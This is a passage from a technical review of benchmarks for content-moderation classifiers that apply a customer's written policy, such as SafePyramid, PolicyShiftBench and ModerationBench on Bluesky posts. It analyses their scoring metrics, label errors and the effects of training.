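| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, implied accuracy per rule | 94.3% | 87.3% | 82.8% |
| Flagging nothing, accuracy per rule | 66% | 78% | 79% |

GPT-5.5's fall from 54.0% to 35.3% therefore does not show that interacting rules are harder for it. If it had kept its L0 accuracy per rule, the longer L1 policies alone would have lowered its exact match to 33%. Its implied accuracy per rule drops only at L2, where the error rate rises from about 4% to 6%. Longer policies do not fully explain the decline of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, because its implied accuracy falls at each level and ends close to what it would get by flagging nothing.

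This calculation treats all rules as equally hard, which overstates GPT-5.5's accuracy at the higher levels. A conditional rule tightens another rule and does not itself belong in the answer, so a model that understands the format gets all the conditional rules right automatically. The average L1 policy has about seven of them and the average L2 policy has ten. Without them, GPT-5.5's implied accuracy is 95% at L1 and 91% at L2, so interacting rules do seem to reduce its accuracy slightly.

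The assumption of independent errors can also be checked against the rule disagreement rate that Zhang and colleagues report, which is the number of rules wrongly flagged or missed, divided by the number of rules in either the model's answer or the reference answer. GPT-5.5's rates of 10.3% at L0, 15.3% at L1 and 30.8% at L2 correspond to roughly 0.6, 1.0 and 2.5 wrong rules per conversation. If these errors were independent across rules, the exact match would be about 54% at L0 and 35% at L1, which is very close to the actual scores. At L2 it would be only about 7% (between 4% and 12%, depending on how many of the errors are false flags). GPT-5.5 scored 12.9%, so its L2 errors seem to cluster, with many wrong rules in some conversations and none in others.

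Shared definitions would explain the clustering. In the voice-recording policy, six of the 32 rules refer to Contested Standing, so a model that misjudges when the dialogue entered that state can get several of them wrong. An unclear definition in a customer's policy may therefore cause more errors than an unclear rule.

These results matter more if a platform has to explain its decisions, because it then needs to identify the right rule. It needs only one correctly identified violation to block a message. One of the looser scores allows one missed rule and one false flag in a conversation with five to nine violations. By that standard, GPT-5.5 succeeds in 85%, 75% and 45% of conversations at the three levels, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b in 72%, 17% and 2%.

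### Splitting the policy and adding reasoning

Judging one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's exact match at L1 from 2.0% to 42.3%. The researchers had already organised the relevant parts of the policy around each rule. The model could evidently apply most rules when given this context, but could not assemble it from a list of 29 rules. GPT-5.5 also gained at L1 but lost six points at L0, where rules don't interact, so splitting a policy doesn't always help. Neither model exceeded about 12% at L2, because splitting up the rules doesn't make strange definitions easier to understand.

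A customer who copied this method would need one call per rule, or 16 to 33 calls per conversation in SafePyramid. The method also does not make a weak classifier accurate. DynaGuard-8B matched only 6.5% of L0 conversations, and its disagreement rate implies that it judged 70% to 84% of individual rules correctly, compared with 66% for flagging nothing.

More reasoning helps on complicated policies. In developers' tests on everyday moderation, a reasoning trace added little or nothing to average accuracy. Similarly, GPT-5.5 did about equally well on L0 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. But its partial-credit score was higher at the highest setting than at the lowest by 5.5 points on L1 and 14.5 points on L2. The extra computation is probably necessary for a platform whose rules have nested exceptions, but not for one with simple rules.

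Zhang and colleagues also tried agent harnesses, programs that let a model work through a task in steps, use tools and check its intermediate results. They ran 300 conversations per level through two programming harnesses, Codex and Claude Code. With Claude Code, exact match for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 33.3% to 41.1% at L1 but only from 19.4% to 20.4% at L2, or about three more conversations. GPT-5.4 gained three to six points at L1 and L2 with either harness and lost about a point or less at L0. Neither harness was adapted to policy work, so a purpose-built one might do better, though it would be far too slow to check live chat.

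### How GPT-5.5 misreads rules

At L0, most errors, often more than 90%, are on decisive rules, and the distractors seldom cause errors. Zhang and colleagues attributed 54% of a sample of GPT-5.5's errors on decisive rules to keyword matching, in which the model finds a rule's words in the conversation without checking who said them or in what sense.

One rule forbids the chatbot from suggesting that an AI system could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it wrote. In one case, the chatbot said that "some might argue it deserves credit" but added that most academic guidelines rule this out. GPT-5.5 marked this as a violation, while the reference answer is that the reply is allowed because the chatbot reported the view and then rejected it. The reference answer is probably right, but a strict moderator could defend GPT-5.5's reading, since the rule forbids even suggesting the idea.

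When GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged a distractor, it had usually ignored a qualifier. For example, one rule forbids giving exact deletion deadlines for biometric data, and GPT-5.5 counted a chatbot's suggestion to delete the data "after the event, perhaps" as an exact deadline. Ignored qualifiers accounted for 58% of the sampled errors on distractors.

At L1, exceptions become the largest source of errors for most models. The usual mistake is to apply an exception because one phrase fits it, without checking the remaining conditions. This accounted for 43% of GPT-5.5's sampled exception errors. In a conversation about moderating videos of exorcisms, an exception applied only if the user asked exclusively about balancing religious freedom against child welfare. The user also asked for detailed moderation steps and criteria, but GPT-5.5 applied the exception anyway. A classifier that makes this mistake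 might leave working exploit code on a security forum because the post mentions a fix, without checking that the post links to the maker's notice, as the forum's exception requires.

Conditional rules cause a different problem at L2, where GPT-5.5 often listed the conditional rule itself as violated when it should have listed only the rule that the conditional tightens. The rate of these false flags rose from 2% per case at L1 to 26% at L2, although the rules followed the same template. In one conversation compared across both levels, GPT-5.5 handled the template correctly in plain language but incorrectly when its conditions used the invented terms.

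### Reference answers, invented cases and refusals

Under exact-match scoring, a wrong reference label lowers a classifier's score as much as a wrong prediction does. If 1% of SafePyramid's rule labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would score about 85% at L0, 75% at L1 and 72% at L2. Models supplied those labels by voting on whether the chatbot had broken each rule. Grok 4.1 wrote the conversations, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote the policies for one level. The three models that had not written a given policy voted on its rules. Before voting at L2, a model had to pass a short quiz on the invented framework.

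Experts then reviewed random samples and removed cases they found wrong or ambiguous. They agreed with the models' labels more than 90% of the time, so the error rate could still be well above 1%. GPT-5.4 voted on the L2 labels, yet it reproduced the full set of L2 labels for only 15.7% of conversations when it read the whole policy at once. Part of that gap comes from the difficulty of long policies, and part may come from labels on which the voters disagreed. SafePyramid has no human scores on the same task, so the size of each part is unknown.

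Wrong reference answers are common enough in other benchmarks to take the risk seriously. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks that test decisions under written rules, though not SafePyramid or DynaBench. In a set of 300 tax problems, the program that produced the reference answers had skipped a required step, and correcting it changed 27 answers. PolicyGuardBench, the test of agents' actions from the UniGuard experiment, had 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels across the training and test data. These conflicts have little effect on scores there because each item has only one label. In the stricter version of the test set, they force at least 61 errors among 11,545 items, or about 0.5%. On a benchmark with 33 labels per item, the same error rate per label would lower a perfect classifier's exact-match score by about 15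 points.

SafePyramid's policies are also less natural than a company's own. SafePyramid wrote exceptions to fit conversations that already existed. In the voice-recording policy, one exception lets the chatbot supply an otherwise banned database design if the user says that a boss wants it and the chatbot warns the user to verify the boss's authority. A privacy officer seems unlikely to write such a rule. All seven conditional rules in the same L1 policy contain the undefined phrase "safeguard Y", apparently an unfilled placeholder. Scores on such text may understate how well a model would apply a carefully edited policy. They may also overstate performance on real posts, which are messier than conversations written to contain clear evidence for each rule.

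The published scores exclude cases in which the model refused to answer. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b refused 0.5%. Counting refusals as wrong answers would lower average exact match from about 35% to roughly 32% for GPT-5.5 and from about 35% to roughly 33% for Claude Opus 4.7.

### OpenAI's test with several policies

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard gives results from the company's own exact-match test, which puts several policies into one prompt. The same table gives F1 scores on two public datasets: a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, which contains questions people asked an open-source chatbot.

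| | Several policies, exact match | OpenAI 2022 set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without policy training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without policy training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

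Policy training raised the 120-billion-parameter model's score by 13.8 points on the test with several policies, but by only about 2.5 points on each public dataset. The public datasets mostly contain familiar harms, so the test with several policies is more informative, but its scores are also the hardest to interpret. OpenAI does not give the number of policies per item. A score of 46.3% would imply about 86% accuracy per policy if each item had five policies, and about 93% if it had ten. The policies and labels are also OpenAI's own, which may favour the models it trained for this work over gpt-5-thinking.

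Despite these scores, OpenAI says that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of labels may be the better choice for complex risks. It gives no figures for the difference. It also warns that the model's reasoning traces can contain invented material, including statements that do not reflect the policy it received. A moderator who reads a trace to find out why the model removed a post should check it against the policy's text.

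### Naming the right rule in newer models

The published SafePyramid scores cover models available in June 2026, and stronger ones may have improved on them since. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test, which compares how often models correctly label a text safe or unsafe with how often they name the right category from a supplied list. Its results now include GPT-5.6-terra, which is newer than any model in the SafePyramid study. Across four datasets, GPT-5.6-terra gave the right safety label in 83.4% of cases but the right category in only 53.5%. The older GPT-5 reached 84.8% and 75.4%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reached 79.7% and 63.3%.

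Newer general models are not necessarily better at citing the rule they apply, although output format can distort these scores. Li and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 scored close to zero on categories because it could answer only in its own fixed format. The gap between safety scores and category scores is widest on HEx-PHI, which contains only harmful requests. On this set, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b labelled 96.5% of requests unsafe but named the right category for only 51.0%. A classifier could get a perfect safety score on this set by flagging every request, without using the policy.

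## Experiments that change the policy and keep the content fixed

A benchmark score reflects both how well a classifier recognises harmful content and how well it applies the policy. Researchers can separate these abilities by giving the classifier the same post twice and editing only the policy in between. Whatever the classifier learned about such posts in training applies equally both times, so if its verdict changes along with the correct one, it must have responded to the edit.

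A classifier that responds correctly to a policy edit may still do so for the wrong reason, because a shorter list or a sterner tone might be enough to produce the right verdict. Careful experiments therefore also include edits that should make no difference. On the security forum, deleting the rule against naming vulnerable organisations should change the verdict on the post about the library from unsafe to safe, while moving that rule to the top of the list should leave the verdict unchanged.

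### Paired accuracy

Suppose a classifier judges 100 posts and gets 80 right before a policy edit and 70 right after it. These totals do not show how many posts it got right both times, because all, some or none of the 20 posts it got wrong before the edit may be among the 30 it got wrong afterward.

| | Right both times | Right only before | Right only after | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
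| Errors overlap as much as possible | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Errors are independent | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| Errors overlap as little as possible | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

Paired accuracy is the share in the first column, the items that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the policy edit. If a is the share it labels correctly before the edit and b is the share it labels correctly after, paired accuracy lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

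When the edit reverses the correct answer, a classifier that ignores the policy can't be right under both versions. Its paired accuracy is therefore zero, even if it scores 80% under one of them. The strict and loose rules in the ShieldLM data form pairs of this kind. The success rates under each rule imply that paired accuracy is between 37% and 50% for GPT-4 and between 82% and 89% for ShieldLM.

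### Removing the rule that a conversation breaks

In the *LPG* paper, Li and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University edited the policies in DynaBench, the benchmark of company rules. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small general model, with and without a reasoning trace. They also tested DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained on DynaBench.

The researchers first removed the whole policy. Accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and F1 dropped below 6%, because the models called almost everything safe. All three models evidently used the policy in some way, but this edit can't show whether they used the right rule. They then removed only the rules that a conversation broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% with a reasoning trace. DynaGuard-8B switched in only 36% and kept flagging the rest, although no remaining rule was supposed to forbid them.

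The meaning of these rates depends on their denominator. Li and colleagues describe it as the unsafe subset, without specifying whether that includes violations the model had missed under the full policy. If it did, a classifier that never flagged anything would score 100%. Their other results make that reading unlikely. Accuracy and F1 together determine what share of all items a model correctly flagged:

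correct flags = F1 × (1 − accuracy) ÷ (2 × (1 − F1))

Qwen3-4B's accuracy of 63.1% and F1 of 26.9% imply that it correctly flagged about 7% of the set. DynaGuard-4B correctly flagged 23% of the same set, so at least 23% of the items must be violations. Qwen3-4B therefore caught at most 30% of the violations and called at least 70% of them safe with every rule still in place. If the published rate covered all violations, it should be about 70% or higher, but it is 64%. Most likely, it covers only the violations that each model originally caught.

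In that case the three rates come from different conversations. If the set kept DynaBench's original 543 items, Qwen3-4B's rate is based on about 37 conversations and DynaGuard-8B's on about 100. Qwen3-4B's 37 are probably the most obvious violations. Sample size alone can't explain the 28-point gap, but a fair comparison would use only conversations that both models caught. Some of DynaGuard's remaining flags may also be correct. If two rules overlap and the reference answer lists only one, the conversation still breaks the other rule after the researchers remove the listed one.

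A customer can repeat this test without extra labelling if moderators have recorded which rules each post broke. Deleting those rules from the policy creates a new test item with a known answer.

### Reordering the rules

Li and colleagues also shuffled the rules, using GuardSet-X, a benchmark in which a single rule decides each item. The table includes GuardReasoner-3B, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

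| | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Same verdict in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with trace | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard lost 7.4 points, the largest fall in the table. It changed its verdict less often than plain Qwen3-4B, but its changes were usually from right to wrong. If the last column measures agreement between the original order and a shuffled one, DynaGuard was right both times on about 71% of items, compared with 64% for plain Qwen3-4B and 72% for Qwen3-4B with a reasoning trace. By that measure, DynaGuard handles reordering about as well as the reasoning model, and the 7.4-point drop makes it look worse than it is.

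GuardReasoner-3B gained 6.4 points from shuffling the policy's rules. The original order was not necessarily the best, so a customer who tests a policy in only one order may get a score that is several points too low or too high. In some policies the order affects the meaning, for example when a later rule overrides an earlier one, so a customer should shuffle only rules that stand alone.

### Latent Policy Guardrail

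Writing out its reasoning made Qwen3-4B more reliable on both tests but took seconds per item. Li and colleagues designed Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), a four-billion-parameter model, to get the same benefit without the written reasoning.

For every training item, a larger model first wrote a trace that covered, in order, what the user really wants, which rules are relevant, and a verdict with the numbers of the violated rules. It received the correct answer in advance so that its reasoning would lead there. LPG then learned to replace the first two parts with ten internal steps. At each step, LPG feeds its own internal state back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would feed in the word it had just written. LPG writes only the verdict as text, such as "unsafe, policy 3". During training, the researchers pushed LPG's internal state at the start of the verdict towards the state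 that follows a full written trace. Without this part of the training, accuracy on GuardSet-X fell by nearly 20 points.

Each training item also came with a newly drawn list of rules in random order, sometimes mixed with rules from other datasets. This kept LPG from learning shortcuts, such as assuming that a rule in a certain position is usually the broken one.

To test the result, Li and colleagues altered DynaBench. They shuffled the rules for half of the items and, for 30% of the violations, removed the rules that had been broken.

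| | Original DynaBench, accuracy | Original, F1 | Altered DynaBench, accuracy | Altered, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.9% | 23.0% | 63.1% | 26.9% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 71.8% | 69.9% | 59.5% | 53.2% |
| LPG | 73.9% | 61.3% | 72.2% | 58.8% |

LPG lost 1.7 points of accuracy on the altered version, while DynaGuard-4B lost 12.3. Qwen3-4B improved because it seldom flags anything and the altered version contains more permitted items. On the altered version, LPG beat the larger DynaGuard-8B by only 0.4 points of accuracy and 2.2 points of F1. LPG took 0.87 seconds per item, compared with 7.0 for Qwen3-4B with a trace.

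LPG's main result is an average accuracy of 84.5% across GuardSet-X and DynaBench, raised largely by its 96.9% on GuardSet-X, where it beat DynaGuard-8B by 15 points. Just over half of LPG's 40,000 training items came from these two datasets. The researchers held back the test items, but LPG was trained on thousands of others from both datasets, while of the two, DynaGuard was trained only on DynaBench. On PolicyGuardBench, which neither LPG nor DynaGuard was trained on, LPG's F1 was 77.9%, DynaGuard-4B's was 77.0%, and GPT-4o's was 87.8%.

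Li and colleagues did not publish a switch-to-safe rate for LPG. The altered DynaBench combines shuffled lists, removed rules and unchanged items in one score, so the score doesn't show how much LPG improves on the 36% that prompted its design.

### SafeEditBench and its five image policies

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* introduced SafeEditBench, which varies both the image and the policy. The team, from Fudan University, Tencent and Peking University, took harmful images and used an AI image editor to replace only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled 62 pairs of original and edited images under five policies. These range from the most permissive, L1, which allows every image, to the strictest, L5, which bans even a kiss and classifies 59% of the images as unsafe.

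The benchmark scores each policy separately, using accuracy for L1, which has no violations to find, and F1 for the rest. These scores can make a classifier that never adapts look better than it is. The general model GLM-4V-9B scored 0% on L1, so it flagged every image under a policy that allows them all. Its F1 on L5 was 73.4%, almost exactly the score from flagging everything (2 × 0.59 ÷ 1.59 = 74%). Its overall score was still 41.2%, well above the 32.8% for QwenGuard-7B, a model built for image safety. Llama Guard had the opposite problem, scoring 100% on L1 and zero on three of the other four policies.

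### PolicyShiftGuard and a score for flips

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by scoring pairs. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 265 images and 28 policies. Each policy applies one of seven risk categories to a setting such as social media, a school or a news archive. For example, the social media policy on violence allows a picture of a toy lightsaber, but the school policy does not. On average, each image appears with seven or eight sets of policies, and all but three images are permitted under some sets and blocked under others.

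Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a toy weapon or comes from a news report, with disagreements settled by majority vote. A short program for each policy then turned these facts into a label, so an image's label can change only if the policy changes. One wrong fact can still produce wrong labels under several policies, although human auditors accepted 95% of the items in a sample.

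The Policy Shift Score (PSS) groups the prompts that share an image and a risk category, and forms every possible pair of one blocking and one permitting policy. A pair counts only if the model is right on both sides. If a model is right on a share a of the blocking prompts and a share b of the permitting ones, the group's score is

a × b

and PSS is the average over all groups. A model that always flags has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores zero. Random guessing would score about 25%.

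In the table, "familiar policies" are the ones PolicyShiftGuard's developers used in its first stage of training, and "held-out policies" are 12 that they didn't use at any stage. The distinction is irrelevant to the other models.

| | Average F1 | PSS, familiar policies | PSS, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
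| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 42.7% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6% | 45.4% | 55.9% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.4% |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B and GPT-5.4 have similar F1 scores but very different PSS. On the familiar policies, GuardReasoner's accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged about four-fifths of all items, which is enough for a respectable F1 when half of them are violations. Its PSS is far below that of random guessing, because random guesses sometimes change when the policy does.

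PolicyShiftGuard-7B starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trains in two stages. The first teaches it to read sets of policies in random order. The second uses 1,908 matched pairs, in which the same image breaks one policy and complies with another. Chakrabarti and colleagues also gave CoPE the same content with opposite labels, but Song and colleagues added a penalty that compares the two sides directly:

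penalty = max(0, m − (s_block − s_permit))

Here s_block and s_permit are the model's scores for "unsafe" under the two policies, and m is a chosen margin. The penalty is zero only when the blocking policy raises the score by at least m. Removing the penalty while keeping the same extra examples cut average F1 from 76.9% to 59.2%, below the 72.9% the model reached after the first stage.

The second stage raised PSS on held-out policies from 57.5% to 70.4% but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1% to 73.8%. For a customer with unusual rules, the gain matters more than the loss. It is less certain how well the gain would carry over to such a customer, because the held-out policies share the training policies' seven categories, kinds of facts and layout.

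PolicyShiftGuard's lead on held-out policies also depends on using PSS rather than accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was right on 78.3% of the individual items under those policies, compared with 69.9% for PolicyShiftGuard-7B. PSS gives every group equal weight, however many prompts it contains, while accuracy gives more weight to images with many prompts. Human reviewers, who judged the items without seeing the labels, were right on 90%.

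### Zentropi's steerability benchmark

Zentropi's own steerability benchmark for text measures how well a model follows different policy stances on the same content. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) gives one score per model but not the formula for calculating it. The table lists these scores beside average F1 on the company's ordinary test across seven harm areas. The score for CoPE-B-A4B comes from the October announcement of its successor, CoPE-B-S1.

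| | Steerability | Average F1, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.777 | 0.78 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | 0.75 |
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.634 | 0.81 |
| jev-1.14 | 0.622 | – |
| claude-opus-4-6 | 0.516 | 0.75 |
| llama-guard-4-12b | 0.045 | 0.52 |

A model that ignored the policy would score about 0.5 on plain accuracy. Llama Guard's score of 0.045 suggests that the benchmark, much like PSS, gives little credit for getting only one side of a pair right. Without the formula, nobody can convert 0.766 into a share of correct pairs or compare it with a PSS of 72%.

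F1 on the ordinary test does not predict steerability well here. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have the same recall on that test, 0.95, and almost the same precision, 0.65 and 0.68, but their steerability scores differ by 0.26. CoPE-B-A4B has a higher F1 than gpt-oss-120b but a lower steerability score, even though contradictory labels were central to its training.

Zentropi built both the benchmark and the model in second place, though a competitor's model ranks first. It attributes the rise from 0.634 to 0.766 to training on more safety areas. If those areas resemble the ones in the benchmark, part of the rise may not carry over to a customer's own rules. A customer choosing between models with scores this close should test them on its own policies.

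### Whether specialised training weakens policy reading

Li and colleagues conclude from DynaGuard's results that training on policies weakened an ability that general models retain, but their experiment does not establish this because they compared DynaGuard-8B with a general model half its size. They would need to run the same test on one model before and after its policy training. Their closest comparison is between Qwen3-4B and DynaGuard-4B, which are the same size. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy was 15 points higher on the original DynaBench and nearly 4 points lower on the altered version, though its F1 on the altered version was still twice as high. It seems to have learned something useful about company rules, along with some shortcuts that fail when the list of rules changes.

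SafeEditBench provides clearer evidence of erosion. It trained one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a single policy and tested it on all five. It compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates correct answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded when its own answers are correct. The L1 column shows accuracy and the others show F1.

| Training (%) | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
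|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Imitation on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Imitation on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The model that imitated L1 answers learned to call everything safe, which was always the correct answer in its training. Training on L4, a fairly conventional policy, lowered the score on L5 by 12 points. Imitating L5 answers did less harm. Scores fell by 7 points on L1 and 1 point on L2, and rose slightly on L3 and L4. Reinforcement learning on L5 produced smaller gains and smaller losses.

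QwenGuard-7B is an extreme example of over-specialisation. It scored 84.6% on its developers' own benchmark but only 32.8% on SafeEditBench, where the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.7%. When asked a multiple-choice question about cars in a street, it wrote a safety assessment instead of answering. Some of the gap between the two models on SafeEditBench may come from QwenGuard-7B's weaker starting point, since the older general model Qwen2-VL-7B scored only 36.7%.

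There is also good evidence that policy training helps. Song and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average PSS from 4.8% to 72.1%. On SafeEditBench, which another team built, their PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7%, 13 points above the general model it started from. For text, Zentropi measured an average F1 of 0.75 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 0.72 for gpt-oss-20b, the same model before policy training. That test does not score pairs, so it shows only that the training did not reduce ordinary accuracy. OpenAI's own scores also rose with policy training, most on its test with several policies.

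The variety of policies in training seems to explain most of this disagreement. Models got worse when all the correct answers in training came from a single policy, and improved when the same content appeared under conflicting policies. SafeEditBench's developers give more credit to reinforcement learning, which did preserve general abilities better than imitation on the same data. But when Song and colleagues replaced their matched-pair training with reinforcement learning on written reasoning, average F1 was 12 points lower. A customer comparing classifiers would learn more by asking how many conflicting policies each was trained on than by asking which training algorithm its developer used.

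## Tests on real platform posts

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of violations than real platforms do. In PolicyShiftBench and AdaptiveSafety, for example, about half of the items break the policy, while nearly all posts on a social network are harmless. False alarms therefore matter much more in daily use than in a balanced test. An operator needs results on ordinary posts to know how many false alarms to expect.

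### ModerationBench

Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench from Bluesky, which makes its posts public, along with the labels its moderation service adds. They collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025, as well as posts from verified organisations, and selected four sets of 1,000 posts.

| Set | Contents | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | An even draw from all posts | 2.7% |
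| Moderated | Posts to which Bluesky had applied one of nine labels, such as "porn", "rude" or "threat" | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that closely resemble the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts from news media, universities, governments and similar bodies | 0% |

Two of the researchers independently judged every post, and they or a third colleague settled the disagreements. A post counts as "unsafe" if it should carry one of Bluesky's labels, some of which cover content the platform allows, such as artistic nudity.

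The policy text has 177 rules in three parts. Eleven are short definitions of the labels. Another 88 give Bluesky's reasons, including its principles and the kinds of expression it protects. The last 78 are enforcement details, which set out what each label covers and exempts. The details for "threat", for instance, exempt hyperbole and dark humour. Majumdar and colleagues gave twelve general models the definitions alone, then added the reasons, the details or both.

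The table shows results on the random posts for four of these models when given the full policy. The published rates are consistent with 988 scored posts, 24 of them unsafe, and the counts below are calculated from those totals.

| | Posts flagged | Unsafe posts found (of 24) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29 | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 38 | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 34 | 15 | 19 | 0.52 |
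| GPT-5.6-terra | 45 | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

The design of Bluesky's system helps explain its low recall. For nudity, gore and self-harm, it uses an image classifier from the company Hive and applies a label only when a score exceeds a fixed threshold (0.96 for self-harm). Human moderators apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

Gemini's F1 is nearly three times as high, but a platform might still hesitate to rely on it alone. Bluesky received about 3.7 million posts a day in this period. At a rate of 13 false alarms per 964 safe posts, Gemini would wrongly flag roughly 49,000 posts a day, more than the 39,000 or so that Bluesky's service labelled.

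On the moderated posts, all four models scored an F1 of 0.92, but a program that flagged everything would score 0.91 because most of these posts are unsafe. The near-moderated posts are a better test, since flagging everything would score only 0.51. Gemini scored 0.83 on them, finding 87% of the violations that Bluesky had missed, with a precision of 0.80.

### Enforcement details and past decisions

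Adding the enforcement details roughly halved the number of random posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The reasons also helped some models, but adding them to the details made models flag posts slightly more often. A customer who has to shorten a long policy should therefore probably cut the reasons before the exemptions. The details alone are about 1,200 words long, well beyond the 400 to 600 tokens that OpenAI suggests in the guide for its own model.

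Majumdar and colleagues call the models' verdicts largely stable across versions of the policy because 95% of Gemma 4's verdicts on random posts never changed. But the other 5% is about 50 posts, more than the 38 that Gemma flagged under the full policy. When nearly all posts are safe, changing a small share of verdicts can greatly change which posts the platform takes down.

The researchers also tried replacing the reasons and details with posts that Bluesky had already moderated, ten for each label, plus ten safe posts. Typical examples of each label worked best. With them, Gemini found the same number of unsafe posts as before and raised one more false alarm. Gemma found 22 unsafe posts instead of 16, but its false alarms rose from 22 to 48.

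Adding examples also made Gemma about 6.5 times slower and raised the cost of running GPT-5.6-terra on the whole benchmark from $63 to $2,001. Choosing the examples most similar to each new post raised the cost further for both commercial models and made the results worse. Averaged over ten models, the false-positive rate (the share of safe posts that a model flags) was 28.7% with similar examples and 13.6% with typical ones.

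This comparison may understate how much past decisions can help. Human annotators considered about 16% of Bluesky's moderated posts safe, so some of the examples were probably mislabeled. Every prompt also contained at least twice as many unsafe examples as safe ones, which could have encouraged flagging. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev, a model that returns scores instead of text, the five most similar past cases and their outcomes. These generally improved its choice of rule when it also had the written policy. Giving past cases to Laya, a similar model, often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from permitted posts.

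### Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral on random posts

Majumdar and colleagues tested two specialised safety models, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, on the same posts. Llama Guard 4 has a fixed taxonomy that a user can override in the prompt, and Shieldstral is the single-question model. The table also includes a general model from each family.

| | Posts flagged | Unsafe posts found (of 24) | False alarms | F1 |
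|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own taxonomy | 114 | 10 | 104 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 74 | 12 | 62 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 66 | 20 | 46 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 338 | 23 | 315 | 0.13 |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 96 | 21 | 75 | 0.35 |

Bluesky's policy cut Llama Guard's false alarms by 40%, but the model still missed half of the unsafe posts. Llama 4, the general model Meta trained it from, missed only four of them. In the moderated and near-moderated sets, Llama Guard often passed targeted insults and non-sexual nudity that the policy explicitly covers. These results are good evidence that training on a fixed taxonomy can make a model less able to follow a different policy.

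The Mistral comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of training. Shieldstral is based on a three-billion-parameter model, whereas the general Mistral model in this study appears to be the 24-billion-parameter one, so some of the gap may come from the difference in size.

Shieldstral missed only one unsafe post, but it flagged 34% of all posts. The *Shieldstral* paper, however, reports an F1 of 91.3% on the developers' own test of custom categories. Both results can be correct, and the number of questions explains much of the difference between them.

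To apply Bluesky's policy, Majumdar and colleagues asked Shieldstral ten questions about each post, one per harm label, and counted the post as flagged if any score reached 0.5. Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" to a share f of the questions about safe posts, and its errors are independent. Then

share of safe posts flagged = 1 − (1 − f)^10

Shieldstral flagged 315 of the 964 safe posts, or 32.7%, which gives f = 3.9%. An error rate near 4% on each question is enough to flag about a third of safe posts. Real errors probably overlap, because a crude joke might trigger the questions on rudeness, intolerance and threats at once. If they do, the average error rate per question must be higher than 3.9% to flag as many posts.

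The next table separates the effect of extra questions from the effect of rare violations. The first two rows are hypothetical and assume that Shieldstral catches 96% of violations and makes errors on 3.9% of questions. The third row shows the actual result.

| | True violations flagged | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
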